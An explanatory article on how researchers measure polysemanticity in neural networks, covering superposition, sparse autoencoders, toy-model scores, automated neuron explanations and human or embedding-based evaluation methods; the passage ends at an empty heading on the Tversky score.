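# Measuring polysemanticity and automated neuron explanation

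## Neurons, concepts and what a score is meant to measure

Polysemanticity is the tendency of single neurons in an artificial neural network to respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons are a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from its internal parts, because they make that much harder. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zoom In* that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single connection is effectively 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

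At first, people sorted neurons into the two groups by looking at them, but large models have too many neurons for that. The language models in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) have about 40,000 to 2 million neurons each. Researchers therefore use other language models for much of the work. These models write a short explanation of each neuron and then score that explanation.

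### Reading a neuron

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokens are whole words and others are fragments. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard", which is one token after a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" without one. The model passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Most of this research studies neurons in the part of each layer called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, which in the simplest case turns negative numbers into zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that token, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 activations per neuron. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which is the usual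 reason for expecting that single neurons might mean something on their own.

Researchers can also study other parts of a network this way. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for anything in a network that turns an input into one number, including weighted combinations of neurons.

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run the network on a large collection of texts or images, rank the inputs by how strongly they activate the unit, and look for a common theme among the top ones. In an example from Feldhus and Kopf (2025), *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a language model derives the description "Personal experiences or opinions" from three text fragments about childhood memories, an appreciation of science and a rewarding career. Such a theme is called a concept, meaning a property of inputs that a person can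 name. Many papers use the word "feature" instead, often both for the property and for whatever represents it inside the network.

Gurnee and colleagues found good candidates for monosemantic neurons in Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained classifiers to detect French passages from a single neuron's average activation, then recorded the chosen neuron's activation on every token. It was active almost only on French text. When they fixed such a neuron at zero in the smallest model (70 million parameters), the model's prediction error rose by 8% on average on French passages and barely changed on other text. They still call monosemanticity extremely difficult to prove. The French neuron also fires on a French name in an English sentence, and a random sample of text would miss a second concept if it were rare enough.

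The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah and colleagues report that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle shape, they generated images optimised to excite the neuron. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element.

A list of top inputs can hide this kind of mixture. Gurnee and colleagues studied a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fires on many unrelated word sequences, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". Across 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 would have mistaken it for a very narrow German neuron.

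### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own direction, meaning its own pattern of activity across the neurons, and the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with two neurons that represent red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1). Adding a third colour means that at least one neuron must take part in representing more than one colour. The colours then interfere with each other, but the interference stays small as long as few concepts are present at once. Gurnee and colleagues found what looks like the same arrangement in a real model. Three neurons in one layer each fire on "social security" and on many other things, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly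 from every other word combination they observed.

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one explanation of it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list superposition among the field's hypotheses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a simple alternative explanation, which is that a network may give its concepts perfectly separate directions that do not line up with the neurons. Each neuron then takes part in several concepts even though the concepts' directions do not overlap.

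Bricken and colleagues add a case with a single neuron, which can only be on or off. Four concepts, A to D, occur equally often and never together, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training that minimises this loss will favour the polysemantic neuron.

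A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to undo superposition. It approximates a layer's activations x as a sum, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f, called a latent, measures how strongly that direction is present. An SAE usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons, and a penalty during training keeps nearly all the latents at zero on any one token. A latent gives one number per token, as a neuron does, so the same methods of explaining and scoring apply to both. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The neuron that tracks this latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

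Neurons are still worth studying. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which units make a model match verbs to their subjects, and needed no more neurons than latents to reproduce the behaviour. They also note that latents can be polysemantic too.

### What counts as one concept

All of this assumes that concepts can be counted. Suppose a neuron activates only on dogs and cats. It is polysemantic if each species is a separate concept, but monosemantic if "pet" counts as one concept. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge in their definition of the term that whether a neuron has one meaning depends on what counts as a single feature rather than a composition of related features.

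The problem arises directly for SAEs, because researchers choose their size. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents that respond to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 512 latents had one. An SAE with 4,096 had three, one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. An SAE with 16,384 had many more. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes the number of latents as a "knob" for the resolution at which we see the model. Most people would consider the single base64 latent perfectly monosemantic, but by the standard of the 4,096-latent SAE it covers three concepts.

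Most people who complain of polysemantic neurons have in mind cases like a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, which only a strange vocabulary would treat as one concept. Cases are harder to judge when the inputs are related but the relation has no everyday name, or has one that the observer doesn't know. In a comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagines a researcher who knows little physics and is studying a direction that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher dismisses it as polysemantic.

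### Why a score comes out low

Automated methods score each unit by how well a short text explanation accounts for its activations. The best-known score, the simulation score, is the correlation between the unit's real activations and those that a language model predicts from the explanation alone. A low score may mean that the unit is polysemantic, that a better explanation exists, or that the model judged the explanation badly.

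OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which introduced the method, suggests that some neurons may score poorly because they represent many distinct concepts, and others because they represent a single concept that people have no word for. The quality of the explanations also mattered. GPT-4 wrote worse ones than humans did, and scores rose when a more capable model wrote them or when GPT-4 revised them in light of counterexamples. The neurons stayed the same, so they cannot account for all of the original shortfall. Feldhus and Kopf object that the judge is itself an opaque language model. A high score may reflect the judge's skill at guessing patterns rather than the quality of the description, and a weak judge can presumably lower the score of a good description.

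A high score does not mean that a unit is monosemantic, either. An explanation can list several concepts, such as "cat faces, cat legs or the fronts of cars", which would be a good explanation for neuron 4e:55. The score measures how well the explanation fits, so someone still has to read the explanation to count the meanings.

Most of these explanations also describe only the inputs that activate a unit, not the unit's effect on the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. In either case, the neuron would have the same top inputs, and the explanation "full stops" would get the same score.

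### Precision, recall and intersection over union

Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example that shows how much the choice of score matters for input-side explanations. It uses six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active on only the first three. Let A be the set of images that activate the neuron, and C the set that fit a proposed explanation.

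- Precision is the share of C that also lies in A: of the inputs that fit the explanation, how many activate the neuron?
- Recall is the share of A that also lies in C: of the inputs that activate the neuron, how many fit the explanation?
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images in both sets, divided by the number in at least one of them.

The explanation "dog" fits two images, and the neuron is active on both, so its precision is 2/2. It fits two of the three images that activate the neuron, so its recall is 2/3, and its IoU is also 2/3. The four explanations compare as follows.

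| Explanation | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", because an explanation that fits every image also fits every active one. A common test shows people the inputs that activate a unit most and asks whether the explanation describes them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this test measures only recall, so "animal" would pass. Precision has the opposite flaw, since "dog", "cat" and "pet" all score perfectly. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the others. Oikarinen and colleagues then built a general test of scoring methods from this example.

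To compute these numbers for real units, someone has to choose the level above which a unit counts as active, because activations are rarely a clean yes or no. Papers also use the terms differently. Gurnee and colleagues predict the concept from the neuron, while Oikarinen and colleagues predict the neuron from the concept, so "precision" in one paper is "recall" in the other. Bricken and colleagues discuss the 81% for the Arabic-script latent under the name of specificity, but it is recall as the table defines it.

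The table also brings back the problem of grain. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a polysemantic unit as one that is active when any of several concepts is present, so an explanation that names only one of them is too specific. If a neuron is active on three images of cats, three of cars and nothing else, the explanation "cat" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The explanation "dog" for the pets neuron also has perfect precision and leaves part of the activity unexplained. The unexplained images show cars in the first case and a cat in the second, but precision and recall don't indicate whether such images belong to a second concept or to the rest of a single broader one.

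## Networks and functions whose answers are known in advance

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a real network uses, so some researchers choose the concepts themselves. Some train a small network on artificial data built from a known set of concepts. Others write a function that behaves like a neuron and ask a language model to work out what the function does. Either way, they can compare the result with the right answer.

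### A score for neurons in toy networks

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on invented data with 512 concepts, which they call features. Each training example starts as a list of 512 numbers, one per feature. A number is zero 63 times out of 64 and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, so about eight features are present at once. The network receives 64 numbers, each a fixed random mixture of all 512, and has to reconstruct the original list using a single layer of neurons, usually 1,024 of them. Since the task is to recover these features, there is good reason to expect the neurons to represent them and not something else.

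To score a neuron, Jermyn and colleagues turn on one feature at a time at full strength and record the neuron's activation. They then divide the largest activation by the sum of all the positive ones:

r = maxⱼ h(Fⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ max(0, h(Fⱼ))

Here Fⱼ is the input with only feature j present, and h is the neuron's activation on it. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so that a neuron that never activates doesn't cause a division by zero.)

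Suppose a neuron's responses to three features are 0.9, 0.3 and 0. They add up to 1.2, so the score is 0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 0.75. A neuron scores 1 only if it responds to a single feature. It scores 0.5 if it responds equally to two features and no others, and 0.1 if it responds equally to ten.

The score doesn't count meanings, though. A neuron with a response of 1 to one feature and 0.02 to each of fifty others scores 0.5, the same as a neuron with two equal meanings. Most people would say that the first neuron has one clear meaning and some background noise.

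Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if its score is above 0.999, which means that its other responses add up to no more than about a thousandth of the largest. They admit that the exact threshold is arbitrary, but it matters less than it might because many neurons score far from it. In a trained network with 1,024 neurons, they found a sharp spike of neurons with a score of 1. In another network of the same size, 503 of the 512 features had one neuron above the threshold and five had two. The best neurons for the other four features scored between 0.9 and 0.999, so a threshold of 0.9 would have changed the result for only those four.

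The spike probably comes from the constant that each neuron adds to its input. In the monosemantic neurons this constant is moderately negative, so a weak signal from an unrelated feature cannot raise the total above zero, and the neuron outputs exactly zero.

The same score also distinguishes networks that perform equally well. Jermyn and colleagues trained copies of the network with different learning rates (how far the weights move at each training step). All the copies reached the same loss, but those with higher learning rates had many more monosemantic neurons. When they started training with the constants at about −1, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried. Even then, 65 polysemantic neurons remained, one more than the number of inputs, and most of these fired on most features. The loss therefore does not indicate how polysemantic a network is in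 this task. In a harder version, where the network had to compute absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses.

Computing the score requires a complete list of features and a way to turn on each one alone, and nobody has either for a language model. Even in the toy networks, the researchers had to know which inputs to test. Features in the absolute-value task can be negative, and some neurons learned to respond to negative values. The original formula would have given a score of 0 to a neuron that responded only to negative values of one feature, although such a neuron is perfectly monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues therefore added the response to each feature's negative value to the formula.

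### Capacity, a score for features

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, also study toy networks with known features, but they score the features instead of the neurons. Their measure, capacity, is the fraction of a dimension that the network gives to a feature. Let Wᵢ be the list of weights that connect feature i to the neurons, which is the feature's direction. Its capacity is

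Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² ÷ Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is zero when two directions are perpendicular and grows in magnitude as they overlap more. The sum in the denominator runs over all the features, including i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and overlap with other features lowers that capacity. A feature the network ignores has a capacity of 0. The features' capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

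For example, a layer of two neurons can represent three features with directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is −½, so each feature has a capacity of 1 ÷ (1 + ¼ + ¼), or two-thirds. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the layer.

Capacity can be perfect even when every neuron is polysemantic. Suppose two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). They are perpendicular, so each has a capacity of 1. In the network that Scherlis and colleagues analyse, neurons square their inputs, so each feature produces an activation of about 0.5 in both neurons. Each neuron would score 0.5 on the measure of Jermyn and colleagues. If we rotate the directions to (1, 0) and (0, 1), both neurons score 1 and the capacities don't change. Scherlis and colleagues set aside polysemanticity that arises because features don't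 align with individual neurons, and study only overlap between features. Capacity is therefore better understood as a measure of superposition than of polysemanticity.

Capacity helps to work out which features share dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues show that the loss is lowest when each increment of capacity goes to the feature where it reduces the loss most. The most important features then get a full dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those in between share. In their squaring network, sharing lowers the loss only if the features' values have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare, large values, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Features that are usually absent have a high kurtosis. With three neurons and six such features of equal importance, each feature gets half a dimension.

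### Puzzles with handwritten activations

Neither of these scores involves an explanation in words. To test explanations, researchers can invent a neuron that has a short description and check whether a language model finds it. If the model fails, the problem lies in the method. If it succeeds, the method can find a short description when one exists, but we still don't know how many real neurons have one.

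OpenAI wrote 19 "neuron puzzles" of this kind for its 2023 work on explaining neurons with GPT-4. Each puzzle consists of a true explanation, some false explanations, and some sentences with activations that a person, rather than a network, assigned to match the true explanation.

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, used the puzzles to compare five ways of showing activations to the explainer, the model that writes the explanation. OpenAI's format lists every token next to its activation. A simpler format, "Summary", gives the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. The explainer wrote three explanations for each puzzle with each format. Lee and colleagues measured how similar each explanation was to the true one using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.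 With GPT-4 as the explainer, the average similarity was 0.856 for OpenAI's format and 0.866 for Summary. They describe the results as on the edge of statistical significance, given the small number of puzzles.

Some of the explanations differ a great deal, even though the gap is only 0.01. The project's web page, also titled *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, shows three puzzles with each explanation marked right or wrong. In one, the invented neuron activates only on years that are historically wrong. With OpenAI's format, GPT-4 described the neuron as responding to years in historical events, and all three attempts were marked wrong. With Summary, it answered "incorrect historical dates", and all three were marked right. In another puzzle, the neuron activates on language about stopping something, but only when it is negated, as in "won't stop". GPT-4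 left out the negation with OpenAI's format and included it with Summary.

Every wrong answer shown for these three puzzles is too broad. Like "animal" for the pets neuron, each has high recall and low precision. A similarity score detects this poorly, presumably because an embedding model produces nearly the same embedding for "historical years" and "wrong historical years".

### Synthetic text modules

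*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023) tested a method called SASC (Summarize and Score) on 54 artificial modules, where a module is any function that turns text into one number. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), each artificial module has a short description, such as "contains sarcasm", and its output is higher the closer a text is to that description in meaning, as measured by an embedding model. SASC searches a collection of texts for the short phrases with the highest outputs and has a language model summarise what they have in common. It then has the model write new texts that fit the summary, and checks whether the module's output rises on them.

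SASC recovered 88% of the true descriptions, against 75% for a simpler baseline that also summarises phrases. In a harder test with a restricted collection of texts, SASC recovered 67% and the baseline 54%. In another, with noise added to the modules' outputs, SASC recovered 68% and the baseline 46%.

Atkinson and Feucht suspect that even the restricted test was too easy. The texts that SASC searched came from the same datasets as the descriptions, so they were likely to contain phrases that fit each description. Someone studying a real neuron can't count on this, because if the neuron's concept is rare, it may hardly appear in the texts.

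### FIND and functions with two concepts

Each puzzle and text module has a single answer, so they don't test whether an explainer can notice that a unit is polysemantic. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) includes polysemantic units in a much larger benchmark of over 2,000 functions. Most of the functions operate on numbers or strings of letters, but 140 imitate a neuron that responds to one concept, and 60 imitate a neuron that responds to two, such as "time and duration" or "winter sports".

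A language model, Vicuna-13B, acts as the neuron. It is instructed to answer 1 if a word is associated with the concept (or with either concept, when there are two) and 0 if not, and the function outputs the probability the model gives to 1. To check this, Schwettmann and colleagues had people list ten words for each of the 140 single concepts. The average output was 0.85 on those words and 0.08 on words from other concepts, so the known answers are slightly noisy.

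The explainers worked in three conditions. In the first, the explainer was an agent that chose which words to try. In the second, it got a fixed list of ten words, two related to the function and eight unrelated, and had to describe the function from the outputs alone. In the third, it started from that list and could then run its own experiments. In one example, GPT-4 chose its own words to test a function whose concept was road transport. The outputs were high for "car" and "bus" and near zero for "airplane" and "boat", so GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. That description is close but slightly too broad, since "train" had scored only 0.13.

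To grade a description, Schwettmann and colleagues gave it to another model along with three words and asked which word the function responds to. Guessing gives a score of about 0.33. The scores below are for the one-concept and two-concept functions together.

| Explainer | Own words | Ten given words | Given words, then own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
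| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

These numbers are out of date, since today's models are far more capable. The difference between the columns shows that GPT-4 could usually name the concept once it had a couple of related words, but often failed to find such words itself. The agents tended to begin with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds only to arachnids. Across the whole benchmark, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often got the general behaviour right but missed an exception, such as when a function gives the capital of every country except those in Asia.

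The grading is also lenient. On the string functions, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 in the multiple-choice test, but the code it wrote to reproduce the same functions gave exactly the right output only 23% of the time. The leniency is a particular problem for functions with two concepts, because a description that misses the polysemanticity completely would still score fairly well. If half of the test words come from each concept and the description names only one, the grader would get that concept's half right and a third of the other half by guessing, for a score of about 0.67.

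### Known answers in trained networks

Later work has extended known-answer tests to images and to the scores themselves. Atkinson and Feucht describe an evaluation of MAIA, an agent that experiments on image models, for example by generating or editing pictures and recording a neuron's response. MAIA's creators built synthetic neurons with known labels. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of an older automatic method, and slightly preferred them to explanations written by people.

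Oikarinen and colleagues test explanation scores on units in trained networks whose concept is known because they were trained to detect it. The final layer of an image classifier has one neuron for each category, so the category's name is the right explanation. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers train to detect a concept of their choice, so its right explanation is known too. A good score should rank the known concept above the alternatives. These units are more realistic than handwritten test cases, but they are also unusually favourable. Neurons in the middle of a network are not trained to match named concepts, so a score that works on the final layer may do worse on them.

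A score can also favour the wrong concept because the sample of inputs is too small. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat neuron explanation as machine learning in reverse, since it searches for a concept that matches a fixed function rather than the reverse. This lets them adapt standard results from learning theory to bound how far a score on a finite sample can lie from its true value. They checked the bounds on synthetic and real data.

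## Human ratings and similarity measures of activating examples

When there is no ground truth, researchers often judge how well the inputs that activate a unit belong together. At first they did this by eye. More recent work uses language models, or embedding models that measure how similar the inputs are.

### Rating scales

Bricken and colleagues compared SAE latents with neurons on a scale from 0 to 14. A rater looked at texts from several parts of a unit's activation range, and at the tokens the unit makes the model more likely to predict, then wrote an interpretation. The score included up to 3 points for the rater's confidence in the interpretation, up to 5 for how consistently the activations fitted it, up to 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it, and up to 3 for its specificity. The median neuron scored 0, which means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis, and the median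 latent scored 12.

The points for specificity discourage vague answers such as "nouns", which would fit many lists of examples. But the same person proposes the interpretation and grades it, so the score depends on that person's imagination as well as on the unit.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) proposed what a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet represents, then used Claude 3 Opus to rate, from 0 to 3, how well that concept fit texts that activate the latent. A text got 0 if the concept was unrelated to it, 1 if the concept was related to the text but not to the part around the active tokens, 2 if the concept was loosely related to the active tokens or related to the words near them, and 3 if the concept cleanly described the active tokens. Weakly activating texts got lower ratings than strongly activating ones. Since every rated text activates the latent,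 these ratings measure only recall.

### One neuron, two corpora

Raters can only judge the examples in a given corpus, and this can mislead them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) found that the sentences that most activate a neuron in BERT, an early language model, often seem to share a single, simple concept. The top sentences from a different corpus also seemed to share a concept, but a different one.

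For example, suppose the ten encyclopedia sentences that most activate a neuron are all about battles, and the top ten sentences from a set of novels all describe someone leaving a room. Either list alone would make the neuron look monosemantic.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to two causes. The first is that common corpora cover only narrow slices of the sentences that English allows, so much of what a neuron responds to may never appear in them. The second is the geometry of the model's internal space, where nearby sentences tend to resemble each other, so the few most extreme sentences in almost any direction can seem to share a theme. The illusion also appeared for weighted combinations of neurons, not only for single neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Most of the studies below draw all their examples for a unit from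 one dataset, so they can't rule out that the unit also responds to a concept missing from that dataset.

### Finding the intruder

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) measure the interpretability of SAE latents without using an interpretation. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if the person can't put the difference into words. A latent for a concept that has no name can therefore pass. They test this with a task called intruder detection.

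1. Sort the texts that activate the latent by how strongly they do so, and divide them into ten equal groups, called deciles.
2. Pick four texts at random from one decile. Each is 32 tokens long, with the active tokens highlighted.
3. Add an intruder, which is a text that activates some other latent but not this one. Highlight random tokens in it, about as many as in the other four, so that the marks don't give it away.
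4. Show the five texts to a person or a language model, and ask which one is the intruder.

The latent's score is the share of intruders found over many such tests. Guessing would find 20%.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They found 64% of the intruders overall and 78% in the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The scores of individual latents are rough because most of them come from only 10 to 20 tests. A latent with a true score of 64% could easily get about 50% or 75% on 15 tests.

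Language models can replace human raters in this task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human scores, close to the correlation of 0.87 between two people who judged the same 40 latents. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, had a correlation of 0.52. People generally found more intruders than the models did. Paulo and Belrose call this good news because it suggests that the models don't rely on patterns too convoluted for people to see.

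A high score doesn't show that a latent has only one meaning, though. Suppose a latent has two unrelated meanings that are equally common, and a perfect rater looks for the text whose meaning no other text shares. Half the time, the four activating texts all have the same meaning or split two and two, so the rater finds the intruder. The other half of the time, they split three and one, so the rater has to guess between the intruder and the odd activating text. The expected score is ½ + ½ × ½, or 75%, which is close to the human average in the highest deciles.

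Another version of the test measures polysemanticity more directly. All five texts activate the same latent, but the intruder comes from a different decile than the other four. If a latent is monosemantic and binary, meaning that it only signals whether one concept is present, its strong and weak activations should mark the same kind of text, and the intruder should be findable only by luck. Across 3,700 latents, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when it came from the lowest decile and the other texts came from the highest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents can't be both monosemantic and binary.

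The model found it harder to spot a strong example among weak ones than a weak example among strong ones. When the four texts came from low deciles, it essentially never beat chance, and it found a strong intruder among weak texts only about 13% of the time. If the latents were monosemantic and measured a degree, such as how angry a text is, the two tasks should have been equally easy.

One explanation is that the strongest examples resemble each other while the weakest vary. A weak text then stands out among strong ones, but a strong text among weak ones doesn't, and may even look like the most typical of the five. Latents with one clear main meaning and scattered weak responses would produce this pattern. The test doesn't show whether those weak responses are noise or belong to a second concept.

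### Crowdsourcing beyond the top examples

Researchers can also hire many people through online marketplaces to judge explanations. Studies usually ask them only about a neuron's top images, which again measures only recall. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2026) instead estimates the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across a whole set of 50,000 images. Workers see an explanation and 15 images at a time, and select those that contain the concept. Labelling every image for a single neuron and explanation would cost about $600, so the researchers needed a way to work with a small sample.

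A purely random sample is nearly useless for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 will miss it completely about five times out of six. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The correlation is an average over all N images:

ρ = (1 ÷ N) Σᵢ āᵢc̄ᵢ

āᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, and c̄ᵢ is the image's concept label (1 if the concept is present, 0 if not), both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Images where the product āᵢc̄ᵢ is large matter most, so the ideal method picks each image with probability proportional to the size of its product.

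The labels aren't known in advance, so the researchers use rough guesses from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image. They also give uniform sampling a weight of 20%, so that every image could be picked. To correct for the uneven sampling, an image ten times as likely to be picked as in a uniform random sample counts a tenth as much. Sampling this way reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

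The other difficulty is that workers make mistakes. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the study took place, about 23% of the labels were wrong. For a rare concept, wrong selections would far outnumber correct ones. At that rate, someone who labelled all 50,000 images would correctly select about 38 of the 50 that show the concept, and wrongly select about 11,500 others.

To deal with this, Oikarinen and colleagues collect several ratings per image and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present. Suppose this probability is 5% before anyone rates the image. If all three workers say the concept is present, the probability rises to 66%. If only two say so, it rises to 15%. A majority vote would treat both images as certain examples. The Bayesian method needs about a third as many ratings for the same accuracy. Together, the two techniques cut the cost by a factor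 of about 40, so the final study of 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000.

That study compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. Linear Explanations performed best. It normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but here it could use only one concept per neuron. Two methods based on language models, Describe-and-Dissect and the agent MAIA, did no better than simpler methods that choose from a fixed list of concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because they focus on the images that activate a neuron most, which makes their descriptions too specific. Linear Explanations, by contrast, is designed to match the neuron's whole range of activations. Even so, its average correlation was only about 0.2. Some of the neurons are probably polysemantic, including one that activates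 on both trains and invertebrates, and no single concept can explain such a neuron well.

A weakness of the ranking is its reliance on SigLIP, which helps to choose the images, sets the starting probability for each image in the main results, and provides the labels from which Linear Explanations learns. When every image had the same starting probability instead, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but on one of them its lead over the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, shrank from 0.09 to less than 0.01. An earlier, smaller version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), also had these two methods in the top two places on average.

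### The MonoSemanticity score

Even at $2 per explanation, asking people about millions of latents would be too expensive. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) proposes an automatic measure for image models, the MonoSemanticity score. It is based on the assumption that a monosemantic unit responds to images that resemble one another.

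The score needs an image encoder, which is a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. The similarity sₙₘ of images n and m is the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Pach and colleagues rescale the unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, and weight each pair of images by the product of the two rescaled activations, aₙaₘ. The score is the weighted average of the similarities:

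MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ ÷ Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images.

Suppose a unit is active on only three images, two of parrots and one of a ruler. The parrot images have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler image. If the activations are 1 and 0.8 for the parrots and 0.1 for the ruler, the parrot pair has a weight of 0.8 and the other two pairs have weights of 0.1 and 0.08. The score is (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.008) ÷ 0.98, or about 0.67. If the ruler's activation is 0.8 instead, the score drops to 0.35.

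(The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. That would give even a perfectly consistent unit a score near 0 if it were active on only a few images. Since the reported scores go up to 1.00, the weighted average is presumably what the researchers computed.)

To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 top images of two units side by side and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority answer of three people matched the score on about 79% of 1,000 such questions. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and over 90% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score therefore tracks how similar the top images look to people. Pach and colleagues didn't ask people whether the images showed one concept, or show them any of the weaker examples that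 also affect the score.

Pach and colleagues used the score to compare the neurons of CLIP, a model that matches images with texts, with the latents of SAEs trained on it. The neurons averaged 0.0135 in every layer they tested, with hardly any variation between them. The latents' average varied with the layer and the size of the SAE, and reached 0.23.

The neurons' nearly identical scores probably come from the rescaling. Neurons in these layers take negative as well as positive values, so an ordinary activation ends up near the middle of the scale rather than at 0. Almost every pair of images then gets a substantial weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of any two images. Most latents are exactly zero on most images, so only the images that activate them affect their scores. Some of the gap between neurons and latents therefore reflects how often they are active, and a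 neuron with very consistent top images could still score about 0.01.

The scores also depend on the encoder, which was DINOv2 for those above. When Pach and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model instead, the neurons' average rose from 0.01 to 0.48, and the average for one set of latents from 0.23 to 0.62. The latents still scored higher, but a score of 0.48 means little if an unselective neuron gets it.

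### The Tversky score

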